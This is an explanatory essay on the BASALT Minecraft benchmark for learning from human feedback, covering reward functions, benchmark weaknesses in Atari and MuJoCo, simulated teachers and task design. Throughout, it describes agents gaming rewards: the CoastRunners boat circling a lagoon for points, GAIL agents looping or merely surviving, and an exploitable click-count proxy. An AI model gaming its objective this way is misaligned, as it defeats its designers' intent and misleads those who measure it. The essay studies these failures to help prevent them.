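# Realistic benchmarks for learning from human feedback as a first project in empirical alignment research

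## Learning from human feedback and the advice to begin with a benchmark

Learning from human feedback is a family of machine learning methods that train an agent from information people give about what they want, such as examples of a task done well or judgements of the agent's attempts. The usual alternative is a hand-written formula that scores the agent's behaviour. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, with an agreed way of scoring, on which researchers compare methods. BASALT, the Benchmark for Agents that Solve Almost-Lifelike Tasks, consists of four tasks in the video game Minecraft, each described in English, with no scoring formula. It opened as a competition in July 2021. Rohin Shah, its lead organiser, recommended it at the time as a first project for people who wanted to do experimental work on AI alignment, the effort to build AI systems that do what their designers intend.

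### Agents and reward functions

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error. An agent is a program that acts in an environment step by step. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), the agent receives an observation *o* at each time *t*, such as a video game frame or a robot's joint angles, and sends back an action *a*. Its policy is the function that maps observations to actions, nowadays usually a neural network. A trajectory is the recorded sequence of observations and actions from running the policy for a while, written (*o*₀, *a*₀), (*o*₁, *a*₁) and so on.

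In ordinary reinforcement learning, the environment also returns a number at each step, called the reward, which is computed by the reward function. Training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward over time, with earlier rewards counting somewhat more than later ones. The reward is the only instruction the agent receives, so a programmer who wants it to win at Pong gives it +1 for each point it scores and −1 for each point it concedes.

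A reward function works when it agrees with what the programmer wants, as it does in Go or StarCraft, where a simple procedure decides who has won. Christiano and colleagues give cleaning a table and scrambling an egg as examples where writing such a function is much harder. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and it isn't clear how to write it. So people tend to pick something simpler that they can measure and hope that it tracks what they meant.

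### The boat race

CoastRunners, a boat-racing game, is the best-known case of that hope failing. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei describe it in OpenAI's post *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). Most players take the aim to be finishing the race quickly, ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. The OpenAI researchers assumed that the score would reflect the aim of finishing, and they put the game into an internal benchmark of racing games.

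The trained agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each pass to hit them just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. On average, it scored 20 percent higher than human players.

The training had worked properly and the algorithm had found a very good way to maximise the reward, but it was the wrong reward. DeepMind (2020) explains this in terms of reward shaping, which means rewarding an agent for intermediate steps so that it learns a distant goal more easily. Unless these extra rewards have a special mathematical form, they can change which policy is best. This happened in CoastRunners, where circling in the lagoon earned more reward than racing. Researchers call it specification gaming when a system scores well on the stated objective in a way its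 designer did not intend.

OpenAI could probably have fixed the boat race by writing a better reward, with a large bonus for crossing the finishing line, but *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* shows a theoretical limit to this approach. The paper considers pairs of reward functions, such as the proxy that a programmer writes down and the reward she really wants. A pair is hackable if some change of policy raises the total of one while lowering the total of the other. Over the set of all stochastic policies (those that choose their actions partly at random), a pair can be unhackable only if the two functions rank every policy identically or one of them is constant and so carries no information about the task.

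The theorem is about what could happen, and I would not read it as a forecast.

 

The theorem is weaker when the policies are restricted, because useful unhackable pairs always exist for deterministic policies and for any finite set of policies. Clark and Amodei also grant that imperfect proxies often work well, though the theorem means there is no guarantee that they will.

In their competition proposal, *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*, Shah, Wild and colleagues (2021) trace the problem to agents treating the reward function as the single source of truth about the best behaviour in every possible circumstance. They would rather treat it as evidence about what the designer wants, which may be flawed or incomplete and which other evidence can correct.

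### What counts as feedback

Shah and colleagues use "feedback" broadly, to mean any information about the designer's intent, whether or not it corrects something the agent did. A reward function is one kind of feedback, and a recording for the agent to imitate is another. The "reinforcement learning from human feedback" used to train chatbots is a narrower case, in which the feedback consists mostly of people's preferences between answers.

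A demonstration is a trajectory that a person produces by doing the task. For BASALT, people played Minecraft while software recorded the screen, their key presses and their mouse movements twenty times a second. Demonstrations are the first remedy OpenAI lists for CoastRunners. Nearly all human players try to complete the course, so an agent that copied them would try to complete it too.

Comparisons ask less of the person. Christiano and colleagues wanted Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, to do backflips, for which they had no obvious reward function and which a person can hardly demonstrate in a body like that. But a person can recognise a backflip. They looked at pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one. After 900 of these questions, which took less than an hour, the robot could do a backflip, land upright and start again. (The researchers answered the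 questions themselves, so this particular result doesn't show how well outsiders would have done.)

One example of a correction is a person pushing a robot off the path it is following. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, argue that the robot should treat the push as evidence about what the person wants in general, rather than just giving way and then carrying on as before.

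Jeon and colleagues treat all three kinds of feedback as choices. The person picks an option that roughly matches what she wants, and the robot infers the reward from her choice. In a comparison, the options are two clips; in a demonstration, they are every trajectory the person could have produced; in a correction, they are every push she could have given. In their example, a robot has to get past a rug to a goal, and the unknown reward depends on whether it stays off the rug, keeps the rug clean and reaches the goal.

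Suppose the person compares two paths that both reach the goal, and prefers the one that avoids the rug. The robot can rule out every reward function that favours going on the rug, but it learns nothing about the goal, since both paths end there. A demonstration of the same route rules out more, because the person could have taken a path that never reached the goal, or one that grazed the rug, but didn't. A correction gives much the same information about the rug as the demonstration, but none about the goal, because every corrected path still ends there.

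The richer signal carries a risk because nobody observes the set of options the demonstrator chose from, and a robot that assumes the wrong set may infer the wrong reward. For example, if the demonstrator didn't know about a shorter path, the robot may conclude that she disliked it.

### Atari, MuJoCo and Minecraft

Researchers mostly test these methods in simulated environments. "Atari" refers to games from the Atari 2600, a home console released in 1977. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) presents software built around an emulator of the console. The software gives the agent a screen of 160 by 210 pixels, accepts 18 joystick actions and typically computes the reward from the change in score. It runs at up to 6,000 frames a second, a hundred times faster than real play.

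MuJoCo, short for Multi-Joint dynamics with Contact, is a physics engine that simulates jointed bodies. Researchers use it for robot tasks, such as making Hopper move forward, and compute the rewards from distances, positions and velocities. According to DeepMind's *Overview*, the company acquired MuJoCo and made it free to use in October 2021, a few months after BASALT opened.

Minecraft is a commercial game in which players explore a world of blocks, dig, build and keep animals, and largely set their own goals. Shah and colleagues chose it for that variety of goals, but it is less convenient than the other two. *Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities*, which introduces a simplified substitute called Crafter, describes Minecraft as slow, and as difficult to use because it needs Java and a window server (the software that draws programs on a display).

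### What Shah recommended

In 2021 Shah was a research scientist at DeepMind with a doctorate from the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, and he ran the Alignment Newsletter, a weekly research round-up. Robert Wiblin later introduced him on a podcast as head of AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind. When Shah announced the competition, he called it "probably one of the best ways to get started on AI alignment" from the perspective of empirical machine learning. He hoped entrants would see firsthand how methods for learning from human feedback behave in practice. The setting was more realistic than Atari or MuJoCo, and the work didn't require a huge amount of background or a company's compute budget.

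In issue 155 of the newsletter, Shah made a weaker claim, calling the competition "especially good as a way to get started with ML research". Someone could learn a great deal about machine learning research from BASALT without doing any alignment research, so the stronger claim needs its own argument. Shah also pointed out that he was recommending his own project.

The advice contains three claims, and any of them could be false even if the others are true. One is that the setting is more realistic, by which Shah means that it is hard to write a reward function for the task and that the agent could have pursued many other goals in the same environment. Neither condition requires the environment to look like the real world, so Minecraft's unrealistic appearance doesn't count against the claim. However, the claim would matter little if the same methods performed best in all three environments.

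Shah also claims that the work needs only modest resources. As evidence, he cites the baseline supplied by the organisers, which trains in a couple of hours on a single graphics processor. It uses behavioural cloning, in which a network learns to predict what the human player did next. He guessed that GAIL, an imitation method in which the agent also has to practise in the game, would take a day or two. These figures are for one training run of a starting point, and they leave out failed runs and the time people spend giving feedback or judging the results.

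The last claim, that the work shows what these algorithms are like in practice, is the hardest to assess, and Shah hedged it with "hopefully". The best evidence would be what entrants ran into when they attempted the work.

Shah also recommended a new benchmark because beginners could contribute to it more easily. By 2021 researchers had worked on the Atari games for nine years, and a beginner who ran a standard algorithm on them was unlikely to find anything new. Nobody had yet tried most of the existing ideas on BASALT, so trying one was a contribution. Working on a new benchmark could also reveal problems that had not shown up on older ones, and a beginner might be the first to identify one and work on a solution.

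This advantage wears off. After two years of competitions, Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues released *BEDD*, a formal version of the benchmark with 26 million image-action pairs. Newcomers now have far more to work with, but the easiest first results on those four tasks have probably already been published.

### Why the organisers thought the research mattered

Shah and colleagues expected better methods for learning from human feedback to be useful in three ways. Most immediately, people could use them to train AI systems for fuzzy tasks, which nobody can specify formally. For example, no formula captures whether a summary of an article is good, because that depends on which details matter in context. Researchers had nonetheless trained a model to summarise well by having it imitate human summaries and then learn from people's comparisons between summaries.

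Their more futuristic example is a virtual assistant. Alice asks it to buy a diamond necklace, without realising that this would leave her unable to pay her rent. A human assistant would probably point this out and ask her to confirm, or might even refuse. No programmer could list in advance every situation in which an assistant should hesitate, but a virtual assistant could learn to check with the user whenever a human would.

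The second route is through law. A legislature could require developers to train their systems to match what a reasonable person would understand by "fair" or "safe", since nobody knows how to define those terms precisely enough to build to them. Shah and colleagues apply this to recommender systems, which companies could train to promote content that people predict would improve a user's well-being. They admit that people disagree about well-being, and that the method can only match some particular person's predictions. A regulator would also need some way to check that the training had worked.

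The third route is value alignment, which means building agents that learn and pursue our objectives instead of fixed ones of their own. The worry is that a sufficiently powerful agent with a wrongly specified objective could cause an existential catastrophe, a much larger version of the mistake in CoastRunners. Learning the objective from people is a natural response, though Shah claimed only that better algorithms would improve matters, not that they would solve the problem. People with bad intentions could also use the same algorithms. Shah and colleagues noted that feedback which teaches a language model to summarise could equally teach it to produce hate speech against a particular group, but they judged that the benefits would outweigh such uses.

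## Why Atari and MuJoCo are weak tests of learning from feedback

For years, researchers tested algorithms that learn from human feedback in environments that already had a reward function. They hid the reward from the algorithm, trained an agent from feedback, and checked how much of the hidden reward the agent earned. This gives an exact score without anyone judging the agent's behaviour. However, in Atari and MuJoCo the agent could often have earned the same score without learning from the feedback, so the score doesn't reliably measure that learning.

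### Scoring agents on a hidden reward

The backflipping robot was a side demonstration. In their main experiments, Christiano and colleagues used eight simulated robot tasks in MuJoCo and seven Atari games, all of which had known rewards. Contractors read a short description of each task and then compared pairs of clips, usually taking three to five seconds per pair. A separate network, the reward model, learned to predict their choices, and the agent trained on the reward model's output instead of the real reward. Each experiment took between half an hour and five hours of human time.

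The researchers repeated the training with a simulated teacher, a program that always picks the clip with the higher true reward. For comparison, they also trained ordinary reinforcement learning agents on the true reward.

With 700 comparisons, the agents came close to that standard on all eight robot tasks. With 1,400 simulated comparisons, they did slightly better than agents trained on the true reward, perhaps because the reward model also gave credit for behaviour that usually leads to reward. Comparisons from people were mostly between half as efficient as simulated ones and equally efficient. On Ant, a four-legged robot, comparisons from people worked clearly better than simulated ones. People had been told to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, which turned out to be useful guidance.

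Atari was harder. In BeamRider and Pong, agents trained on 3,300 simulated comparisons matched or came close to ordinary reinforcement learning. In Seaquest and Qbert, agents reached that level more slowly, and in Space Invaders and Breakout they improved a lot but never reached it. The contractors gave 5,500 comparisons per game, which often worked about as well as 40 percent fewer simulated ones. With their feedback, the agent never got past the first level of Qbert, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. But in Enduro, a driving game, their feedback led to better results than ordinary reinforcement learning. An agent acting at random rarely overtakes another car, so it rarely earns any reward, but the contractors gave credit for getting closer to other cars.

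These comparisons between people and the program are rough, because each human result comes from a single run and one of the researchers gave the feedback for two of the robot tasks. The contractors also had an easy goal to communicate. For Hopper, their instructions were to favour the clip where the robot's centre moved further right, and to break ties by height. These instructions are nearly a reward function in words, so the experiment shows that people can communicate a goal the researchers already knew how to write down.

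### Games that reward curiosity

Shah and colleagues object that these environments can themselves provide information about the goal. In many Atari games, a player who makes the wrong moves gets stuck or dies, so an agent that just keeps going will score points even if nobody has told it to.

Their main evidence is Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, who trained agents in 54 environments, including 48 Atari games, without ever showing them the score. The agents' only reward was for reaching situations they couldn't predict. A network *f* took the current observation *x*ₜ and the action *a*ₜ and predicted the next observation, and the reward was its squared error:

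*r*ₜ = ‖*f*(*x*ₜ, *a*ₜ) − φ(*x*ₜ₊₁)‖²

Here φ converts a screen into a list of features, which are easier to predict than raw pixels. The prediction error shrinks in places where the agent has already spent a lot of time, so the agent gets more reward by going somewhere new.

Breakout shows why this produces a good score. The player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. Each hit makes the remaining pattern more complicated and harder to predict, while running out of lives brings back the full wall, which the agent has seen many times. An agent looking for surprises therefore keeps the ball in play and breaks bricks, which also scores points.

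Burda and colleagues trained agents on curiosity, without the game score, across all the Atari games. The agents outscored a random player in 75 percent of games with one kind of features and in 70 percent with another. In some games, they did about as well as agents trained on the score. Shah and colleagues say that such agents "tend to get high ground-truth reward", which seems to me too strong a summary of those percentages, because beating a random player is a low bar. In a few games, such as Atlantis and Ice Hockey, the curiosity-trained agents did worse than random play.

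Even so, the result undermines the test in every game where curiosity works. If an agent trained on human comparisons does well at Breakout, the comparisons may have contributed little. A control would be to train the same agent without feedback and report the difference in scores.

Burda and colleagues also withheld the signal that an episode has ended, because it reveals even more. They point out that a reward of +1 for every step an agent stays alive, and nothing on death, is enough for a high score in Breakout.

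### Hopper and the value of staying upright

The same thing happens in MuJoCo, and there the arithmetic is simple enough to check. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, studied the imitation method GAIL, which trains a second network, the discriminator, to distinguish the expert's behaviour from the agent's. For each state *s* and action *a*, it outputs *D*(*s*, *a*), its estimate of the probability that they came from the expert. The agent then receives the reward

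*r*(*s*, *a*) = −log(1 − *D*(*s*, *a*)),

which is larger when the agent looks more like the expert.

Kostrikov and colleagues replaced the discriminator with an untrained one that output 0.5 for everything. The reward was then −log(0.5) = log 2, or about 0.69, at every step, whatever the robot did, so it contained no information about the expert.

A Hopper episode ends when the robot falls over. An agent that falls after 100 steps collects a total reward of about 69, while one that stays up for 1,000 steps collects about 693. Any policy that keeps the robot from falling is therefore optimal, and the agent can learn one without any demonstrations.

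The true reward also pays for staying up. In the standard Gym version of Hopper, the robot gets 1 point for every step it remains upright, plus its forward speed, minus a small charge for effort, and an episode lasts at most 1,000 steps. A robot that simply stands there for the whole episode earns

1,000 steps × 1 point + 0 for forward movement ≈ 1,000.

Kostrikov and colleagues' agent scored around 1,000, about a third of what the expert earned. That matches the reward for survival, which suggests that most of the agent's score came from surviving. Someone who saw only the score could easily conclude that the agent had learned a third of the expert's skill, when it had learned nothing from the expert.

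It even outscored behavioural cloning, but the researchers had followed earlier work in keeping only every twentieth step of each demonstration to make imitation harder. With complete demonstrations, cloning is competitive with GAIL.

A reward that is always positive causes trouble when the task is to finish quickly. Kostrikov and colleagues give an example with three states, in which the expert moves from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. The agent could instead go from 1 to 2, back to 1, to 2 again, and only then to the goal. Let *a* be the reward for moving from 1 to 2 and *b* the reward for reaching the goal. The backward move earns roughly nothing, because the expert never made it. If γ is the discount factor, by which each later step counts for less, the two routes are worth:

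- expert's route: *a* + γ*b*
- route with a loop: *a* + γ²*a* + γ³*b*

With the usual γ of 0.99, the expert's route is worth more than looping only if *a* is below about 2 percent of *b*. A fully trained discriminator would make *a* about 63 percent of *b*, so the agent does better by looping, like the boat in CoastRunners. In a simulated task where a robot arm had to reach a block quickly, this formula failed completely even with 600 human demonstrations.

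Another common formula, log *D*, has the opposite problem. It is always negative, so the agent can gain by ending the episode early. To choose between these formulas, a researcher needs to know whether the true reward favours survival or speed, but on a real task the true reward would not be available.

Both problems have partial fixes. Kostrikov and colleagues treat the end of an episode as a state with its own learned reward, so the discriminator can learn whether the expert tends to end up there. Christiano and colleagues had already removed the clue in 2017. When a robot fell, their environment applied a penalty instead of ending the episode, and the agent had to learn about the penalty from comparisons. They ran each Atari game as one continuous episode and blacked out the score, and in Enduro the speedometer too.

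These changes should make a survival bonus much harder to exploit. They don't address what Burda and colleagues found, because the agents in that work had no end-of-episode signal either. The remaining clues come from how people design games, which show new things to players who do well. A researcher can't remove those clues without changing the game.

### Tuning on the hidden reward

Another problem is that the researcher can see the reward even though the algorithm can't. Shah's blog post announcing BASALT gives the example of Alice, who is using 20 demonstrations to train an imitation algorithm on a simulated robot. She suspects that some demonstrations are hard to learn from, so she trains 20 agents, leaving out a different demonstration each time, and checks how much reward each agent gets. She then drops the demonstrations that seem to hurt performance, and her score goes up by 20 percent.

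The improvement is real on that benchmark, but Alice couldn't have found it on a task without a reward function. Her method used 20 demonstrations plus 20 measurements of the true reward, but she would probably report only the demonstrations.

Researchers do something similar in published work whenever they choose hyperparameters (settings fixed before training, such as the learning rate) by their effect on the true reward. In *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) trained more than 500,000 agents to find out which settings matter in GAIL and its relatives, and ranked the settings by the environment's reward. For each option, they report the 95th percentile of performance, which they describe as roughly what a researcher could expect after trying 13 random configurations. (The chance that all 13 fall below the 95th percentile is 0.95¹³, or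 about one half.) But the researcher would need the true reward to pick the best of the 13.

This matters more because no single configuration works everywhere. Orsini and colleagues found that rescaling observations to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 could greatly improve or greatly harm an agent, depending on the environment. The effect was often much larger than that of switching learning algorithms. Someone with a new task and no reward function would have little basis for deciding whether to rescale.

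Christiano and colleagues tuned less. They reused settings that had worked for ordinary reinforcement learning and adjusted only one. But those settings came from experiments with a visible reward, so some information about the reward still influenced their results.

A reasonable defence of tuning is that comparisons between algorithms are fairer when each runs with good settings. Alice could also do her experiment honestly on a real task by having people watch all 20 agents and say which behave best, but she ought to count their time as part of the feedback her method needs. On a benchmark with a hidden reward, the need for that time doesn't show up anywhere.

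### Demonstrations made by machines

When a reward function is available, researchers also don't need people to give demonstrations, because they can train an agent on the true reward and record what it does. Orsini and colleagues did this for five MuJoCo tasks. For two others, in which a simulated hand opens a door or hammers a nail, they had demonstrations from both a trained agent and a person, and could compare the two.

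The best choice of reward formula changed with the source. With machine-made demonstrations, the best was the one from AIRL, a relative of GAIL:

*r*(*s*, *a*) = ln *D*(*s*, *a*) − ln(1 − *D*(*s*, *a*)).

With human demonstrations, GAIL's original reward, −ln(1 − *D*), did better. Showing the discriminator the expert's actions as well as the states usually helped with machine-made demonstrations but hurt with human ones. Human demonstrations also worked better with smaller discriminators and more regularisation (techniques that stop a network from memorising its training examples).

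Orsini and colleagues suggest an explanation for the change in formula. Each formula corresponds to a measure of how far the agent's behaviour is from the expert's. GAIL's measure has a maximum, which limits the penalty for visiting a state the expert never visited. AIRL's has no maximum, so the penalty for a single visit is infinite if the discriminator is perfect.

A trained agent can in principle reproduce another trained agent's behaviour, but it may be unable to reproduce a person's. For example, people pause to think, and in these recordings they could stop whenever they thought they had finished, while the imitating agent always had to continue for exactly 200 steps. If an exact match is impossible, a limited penalty for mismatches probably causes fewer problems.

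Orsini and colleagues warn against drawing general conclusions from only two tasks. Part of the difference may come from how these recordings were set up rather than from how people behave in general. The scoring is also slightly off, because the door task gives the most reward for a fully open door and some people stopped just short of that. I still find the result worrying for a benchmark. A researcher who tested only on machine-made demonstrations would have chosen the wrong formula for the human ones, and could not have detected the mistake from the results.

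Some methods have since incorporated synthetic demonstrations. *SD2AIL* (2025) puts a diffusion model, the type of network behind many image generators, inside the discriminator and uses it to generate "pseudo-expert" demonstrations, which it adds to the real expert ones. This use of synthetic data is different because it is meant to get more out of a small set of demonstrations. But it makes the origin of that first set more important, so a newcomer reading such results should check whether a person or a program produced it.

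### Why researchers still use simple environments

The best reason for continuing to use Atari and MuJoCo despite these problems is that the alternative is very hard to carry out. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark for learning from comparisons, does not use real people, because nobody has access to a person's true reward function and collecting human answers is slow.

On their robot-arm tasks, Lee and colleagues allowed up to 20,000 comparisons in a training run. A person would need between 17 and 28 hours to make that many, at the three to five seconds per comparison that Christiano and colleagues measured. Lee and colleagues repeated each experiment ten times because results in reinforcement learning vary a lot between runs, so testing one algorithm on one task would take between 170 and 280 hours of human time. A simulated teacher answers immediately and gives the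 same answers to anyone who repeats the experiment.

A known reward also makes it easier to find out why a method works. Christiano and colleagues removed parts of their system one at a time and measured the effect on performance, using simulated comparisons throughout. When they collected all the comparisons at the start of training instead of spreading them out, the true reward showed that the reward model for Pong sometimes captured the goal of not losing points but missed the goal of scoring them. The agent then played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence.

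I think these environments are still useful for catching bugs and for comparing two versions of the same algorithm, since any free reward from the environment is likely to help both. Good results in them are much weaker evidence that a method would work with real people on a task nobody can score.

### Simulated teachers that make mistakes

B-Pref is designed to keep the speed of simulation while making the teacher less perfect. In two of its four tasks a simulated robot walks, and in the other two a robot arm presses a button or sweeps an object into place. The teacher sees two clips, each *H* steps long, and computes their total true rewards, *R*₀ and *R*₁. Lee and colleagues define six teachers, five of which each depart from perfect answers in one way.

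| Teacher | How it answers | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Prefers the clip with the larger total reward | no errors |
| Stoc | Prefers clip 1 with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−β(*R*₁ − *R*₀))) | β = 1 |
| Mistake | Gives Oracle's answer, but reverses it with probability ε | ε = 0.1 |
| Skip | Gives no answer if both totals are below a threshold δ | δ > 0 |
| Equal | Calls the clips equally good if *R*₀ and *R*₁ differ by less than δ | δ > 0 |
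| Myopic | Prefers the clip with the larger Σ γ^(*H*−*t*) *r*ₜ, so later steps count for more | γ = 0.9 |

Stoc makes most of its errors on close calls. When the totals differ by 2, it picks the better clip about 88 percent of the time, and when they are equal, it picks at random. Mistake is as likely to get an obvious comparison wrong as a difficult one, like a person who sometimes presses the wrong key. Myopic puts nearly all its weight on the end of the clip. In the walking tasks, where a clip has 50 steps, the first step counts for about 0.6 percent as much as the last.

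The threshold for Skip and Equal rises as the agent improves:

δ = (*H* / *T*) × *R*_avg × 0.1,

where *T* is the length of an episode and *R*_avg is the agent's current average reward per episode. In other words, it is a tenth of what the agent typically earns in a clip of that length. If an agent earns 600 over 1,000 steps, for instance, the threshold for a 50-step clip is 3. (Anyone reimplementing the benchmark should know that its appendix gives ε = 0 for Mistake, which would make it identical to Oracle. The main text has 0.1.)

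Lee and colleagues score an agent on the walking tasks by dividing its average true reward by that of an agent trained directly on the true reward, so a score of 1 means that the agent trained on comparisons did equally well. For the robot arm, they use the success rate. The walking tasks allow between 500 and 2,000 comparisons, and the arm tasks 10,000 or 20,000.

They tested an updated version of Christiano and colleagues' method and a newer one called PEBBLE, which explores on its own before asking for any comparisons. PEBBLE did better in most environments. Both methods worked fairly well with Oracle, Skip and Equal, but often did badly with Mistake and Stoc, the two teachers that can give wrong answers. Reversing one answer in ten was enough to hurt performance. Softening the training labels, a standard remedy for noisy data, barely helped.

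More surprisingly, on the harder walking task, which used a four-legged robot, agents learned more from Equal and Skip than from Oracle, the perfect teacher. Oracle has to pick a winner even when two clips are almost identical, so the reward model may learn distinctions that don't matter.

B-Pref is a clear improvement on testing with Oracle alone, and later researchers have adopted its teachers. *RIME* (2024), a method designed for noisy comparisons, uses B-Pref's definitions of Oracle, Equal and Mistake, including the factor of 0.1 in the threshold. But B-Pref doesn't address tuning. Lee and colleagues optimised every algorithm's hyperparameters separately for each environment, which they could only do because they had the true reward.

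They also acknowledge that none of their teachers may match a real person, and suggest combining several kinds of error. That would help, but I doubt it would be enough. All six teachers start from the true reward, and the five imperfect ones then blur it, withhold it or get it wrong. The contractors in Christiano and colleagues' experiments sometimes gave better guidance than the reward function did. In Enduro they rewarded progress that the game's score ignored, and with Ant their preference for an upright robot worked better than the bonus in the hand-written reward. A teacher simulated from the true reward can't improve on it in this way, and nobody can build one for a task that has no reward function.

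## Minecraft tasks with no reward function

BASALT's organisers looked for tasks where nobody has a true reward function to hide from the algorithm. Shah had two criteria for realism: the reward function should be hard to write, and many other goals should be possible. These criteria determined most of the benchmark's design, including its use of human judges and the choice of Minecraft.

### From the criteria to the design

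A program that could accurately score any attempt at a task would be a reward function, because a researcher could train an agent on its scores. So if a reward function is too hard to write, an accurate scoring program is too, and Shah concluded that people would have to judge the agents. In BASALT, a judge watches videos of two agents attempting the same task from the same starting point and picks the better one. A rating system called TrueSkill turns many such choices into scores.

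Rough measures are still possible. Milani and colleagues suggest counting right mouse clicks as a proxy for the number of blocks placed, since an agent that never places a block can't have built a house. They would use the count to monitor training but warn against training an agent to increase it, because the agent could easily exploit it. (It would only have to keep clicking.)

BASALT uses an open world because the environment had to make other goals possible. In Pong, the player either returns the ball or loses the point, so there is little else to aim for. Two of BASALT's tasks start in a village, where the agent has to build an animal pen in one and a house in the other. The village doesn't show which of these the designer wants. The starting items offer a clue, since a person who finds 64 fences in her inventory will probably think of a pen, but an agent that knows nothing about Minecraft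 can't use that clue.

The agent also has to decide when to end the episode. An agent trained only on curiosity, like the ones that did well at Breakout, might well wander into a cave, but it would have no reason to end the episode there, as the cave task requires.

### The four tasks

The items and time limits below come from the documentation of MineRL, the software that connects learning agents to Minecraft. The human times are the average lengths of the demonstrations that Milani and colleagues released.

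| Task | Starting place | Items supplied | Time limit | Average human time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FindCave | Plains | None | 3 min | 1 min |
| MakeWaterfall | Steep hills | Water bucket, 20 cobblestones, stone pickaxe, stone shovel | 5 min | 1 min 24 s |
| CreateVillageAnimalPen | Village | 64 fences, 64 gates, one each of carrot, wheat and wheat seeds | 5 min | 1 min 59 s |
| BuildVillageHouse | Village | 64 each of 28 materials, stone pickaxe, stone axe | 12 min | 6 min 31 s |

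The organisers built all four tasks around concepts that a program can't easily identify. They meant FindCave to be the easiest and BuildVillageHouse the hardest (Shah, Wang et al., 2022, *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*).

In FindCave, the agent has to explore until it is inside a cave and then end the episode. "Cave" is hard for a programmer to define because a hole that the agent has dug looks much like a natural cave from the inside, with dark stone on every side. The current description forbids digging down from the surface to find a cave, but the 2021 description didn't.

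In MakeWaterfall, the agent must use its bucket to make a beautiful waterfall, then move to a good viewpoint and take a "picture" of it. Minecraft has no camera, so whatever the agent is looking at when it ends the episode counts as the picture. The released task supplies one bucket of water instead of the two in the organisers' proposal, but one is enough for a large waterfall.

CreateVillageAnimalPen is the easiest of the four to turn into a checklist. The pen must stand next to a house, have at least one gate and hold at least two animals, all of the same type. The animals can be chickens, cows, pigs or sheep, though the instructions for the people who recorded demonstrations also allowed rabbits. A program that could read the position of every fence and animal could check most of these requirements.

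The instruction not to harm the village is the hard part. The organisers told demonstrators that harm included taking animals from existing pens, damaging houses or farms, and attacking villagers. But demonstrators were allowed to reshape the ground to make room for the pen and to kill animals of the wrong type that got into it. A penalty for every changed block or dead animal would therefore punish permitted behaviour.

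In BuildVillageHouse, the agent has to build a house in the style of the village, in an appropriate place and without harming the village. It then gives a short tour, turning slowly to show the walls and roof. Village styles vary with the landscape, and desert villages use different materials from those in snowy forests. A program that compared the new house with the existing ones block by block would give the highest score to an exact copy, but the organisers told demonstrators that they were more interested in slight deviations that kept the style.

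### Writing a reward for a waterfall

It helps to try writing a reward for MakeWaterfall. The reward has to be computed from the images the agent sees, because the rules forbid reading the game's internal data. Assume that a programmer already has a reliable detector for water, and let *w* be the share of the final image that it labels as water. The simplest reward is

*R* = *w*.

A pleasant picture might have a waterfall filling a fifth of the image, for a reward of 0.2. An agent that walks up to the water until it fills the whole view gets 1. It could also get 1 at a lake or a natural waterfall, without using its bucket.

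The programmer can require the agent to use the bucket. The picture of the bucket at the bottom of the screen changes when it is empty, so a program can detect this. Let *b* be 1 if the agent has emptied the bucket and 0 otherwise:

*R* = *b* × *w*.

Now the agent can pour its water onto flat ground, walk to the nearest lake and collect the full reward. The program has to determine whether the water in the picture came from the bucket, which a single image can't show. AIcrowd, the platform that hosted the competition, warned entrants that an agent without memory would have the same trouble telling its own waterfall from a natural one. A program could track where the agent poured the water by adding up its movements, but the estimate would drift whenever the agent slipped or bumped into something.

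Suppose the programmer solves that too, and gives the most reward when water fills a fifth of the image and is near the centre. The agent could still pour its water off a low ledge and photograph it against a wall of dirt, which would meet every condition but make an ugly picture. Adding conditions for height, sky and framing would exclude this picture, but they would also be stand-ins for "beautiful", and the agent could satisfy each in some unexpected way.

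The judges in the 2022 competition answered such questions directly by saying, for each pair of videos, which player had chosen the better location and which had taken the better picture. Milani and colleagues found that the entry from team GoUp came closer than its rivals to the rate at which human players made waterfalls, but did poorly on location and picture quality. A program that only checked for a waterfall would have missed these weaknesses.

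A good reward for MakeWaterfall may be possible to write, but Shah claims that writing one would take a very large amount of time, more than building a system that learns from demonstrations. He and the other organisers tried to think of hand-written solutions to their candidate tasks, and dropped a couple of tasks as a result. Whether hand-written rules would be enough for the remaining four was still in dispute when the competition opened.

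### What the agent sees and does

BASALT uses Gym, a standard Python interface for reinforcement learning, but its environments return no reward. The game runs at 20 steps a second, so a five-minute task can involve 6,000 actions.

In 2021, according to MineRL's *General Information*, the agent received a 64-by-64-pixel image, a count of the items it was carrying and the name of the item in its hand. Its actions were simpler than a person's. For example, it could select the water bucket by name, and it threw a snowball to end the episode.

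The organisers made the interface much closer to a human player's for the second competition, as AIcrowd's *Welcome to NeurIPS 2022* (2022) announced. The agent now gets only a 360 by 640 image, which has 56 times as many pixels as before. The newer edition of MineRL's *General Information* lists 23 on/off controls, such as forward, jump and attack, plus a camera movement in degrees. To craft an item, the agent must open the inventory screen and use the mouse. Pressing escape ends the episode.

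In 2021, a beginner could easily have missed a difference between the training and evaluation images. By default, agents trained on images that the game drew at low resolution. During evaluation, the game drew larger images for the judges and shrank them for the agent. The two kinds of small image look identical to a person, but a neural network that works well on one may fail on the other. AIcrowd guessed that this wouldn't matter much, but told cautious entrants to train on the shrunken images, which could take two to three times as long.

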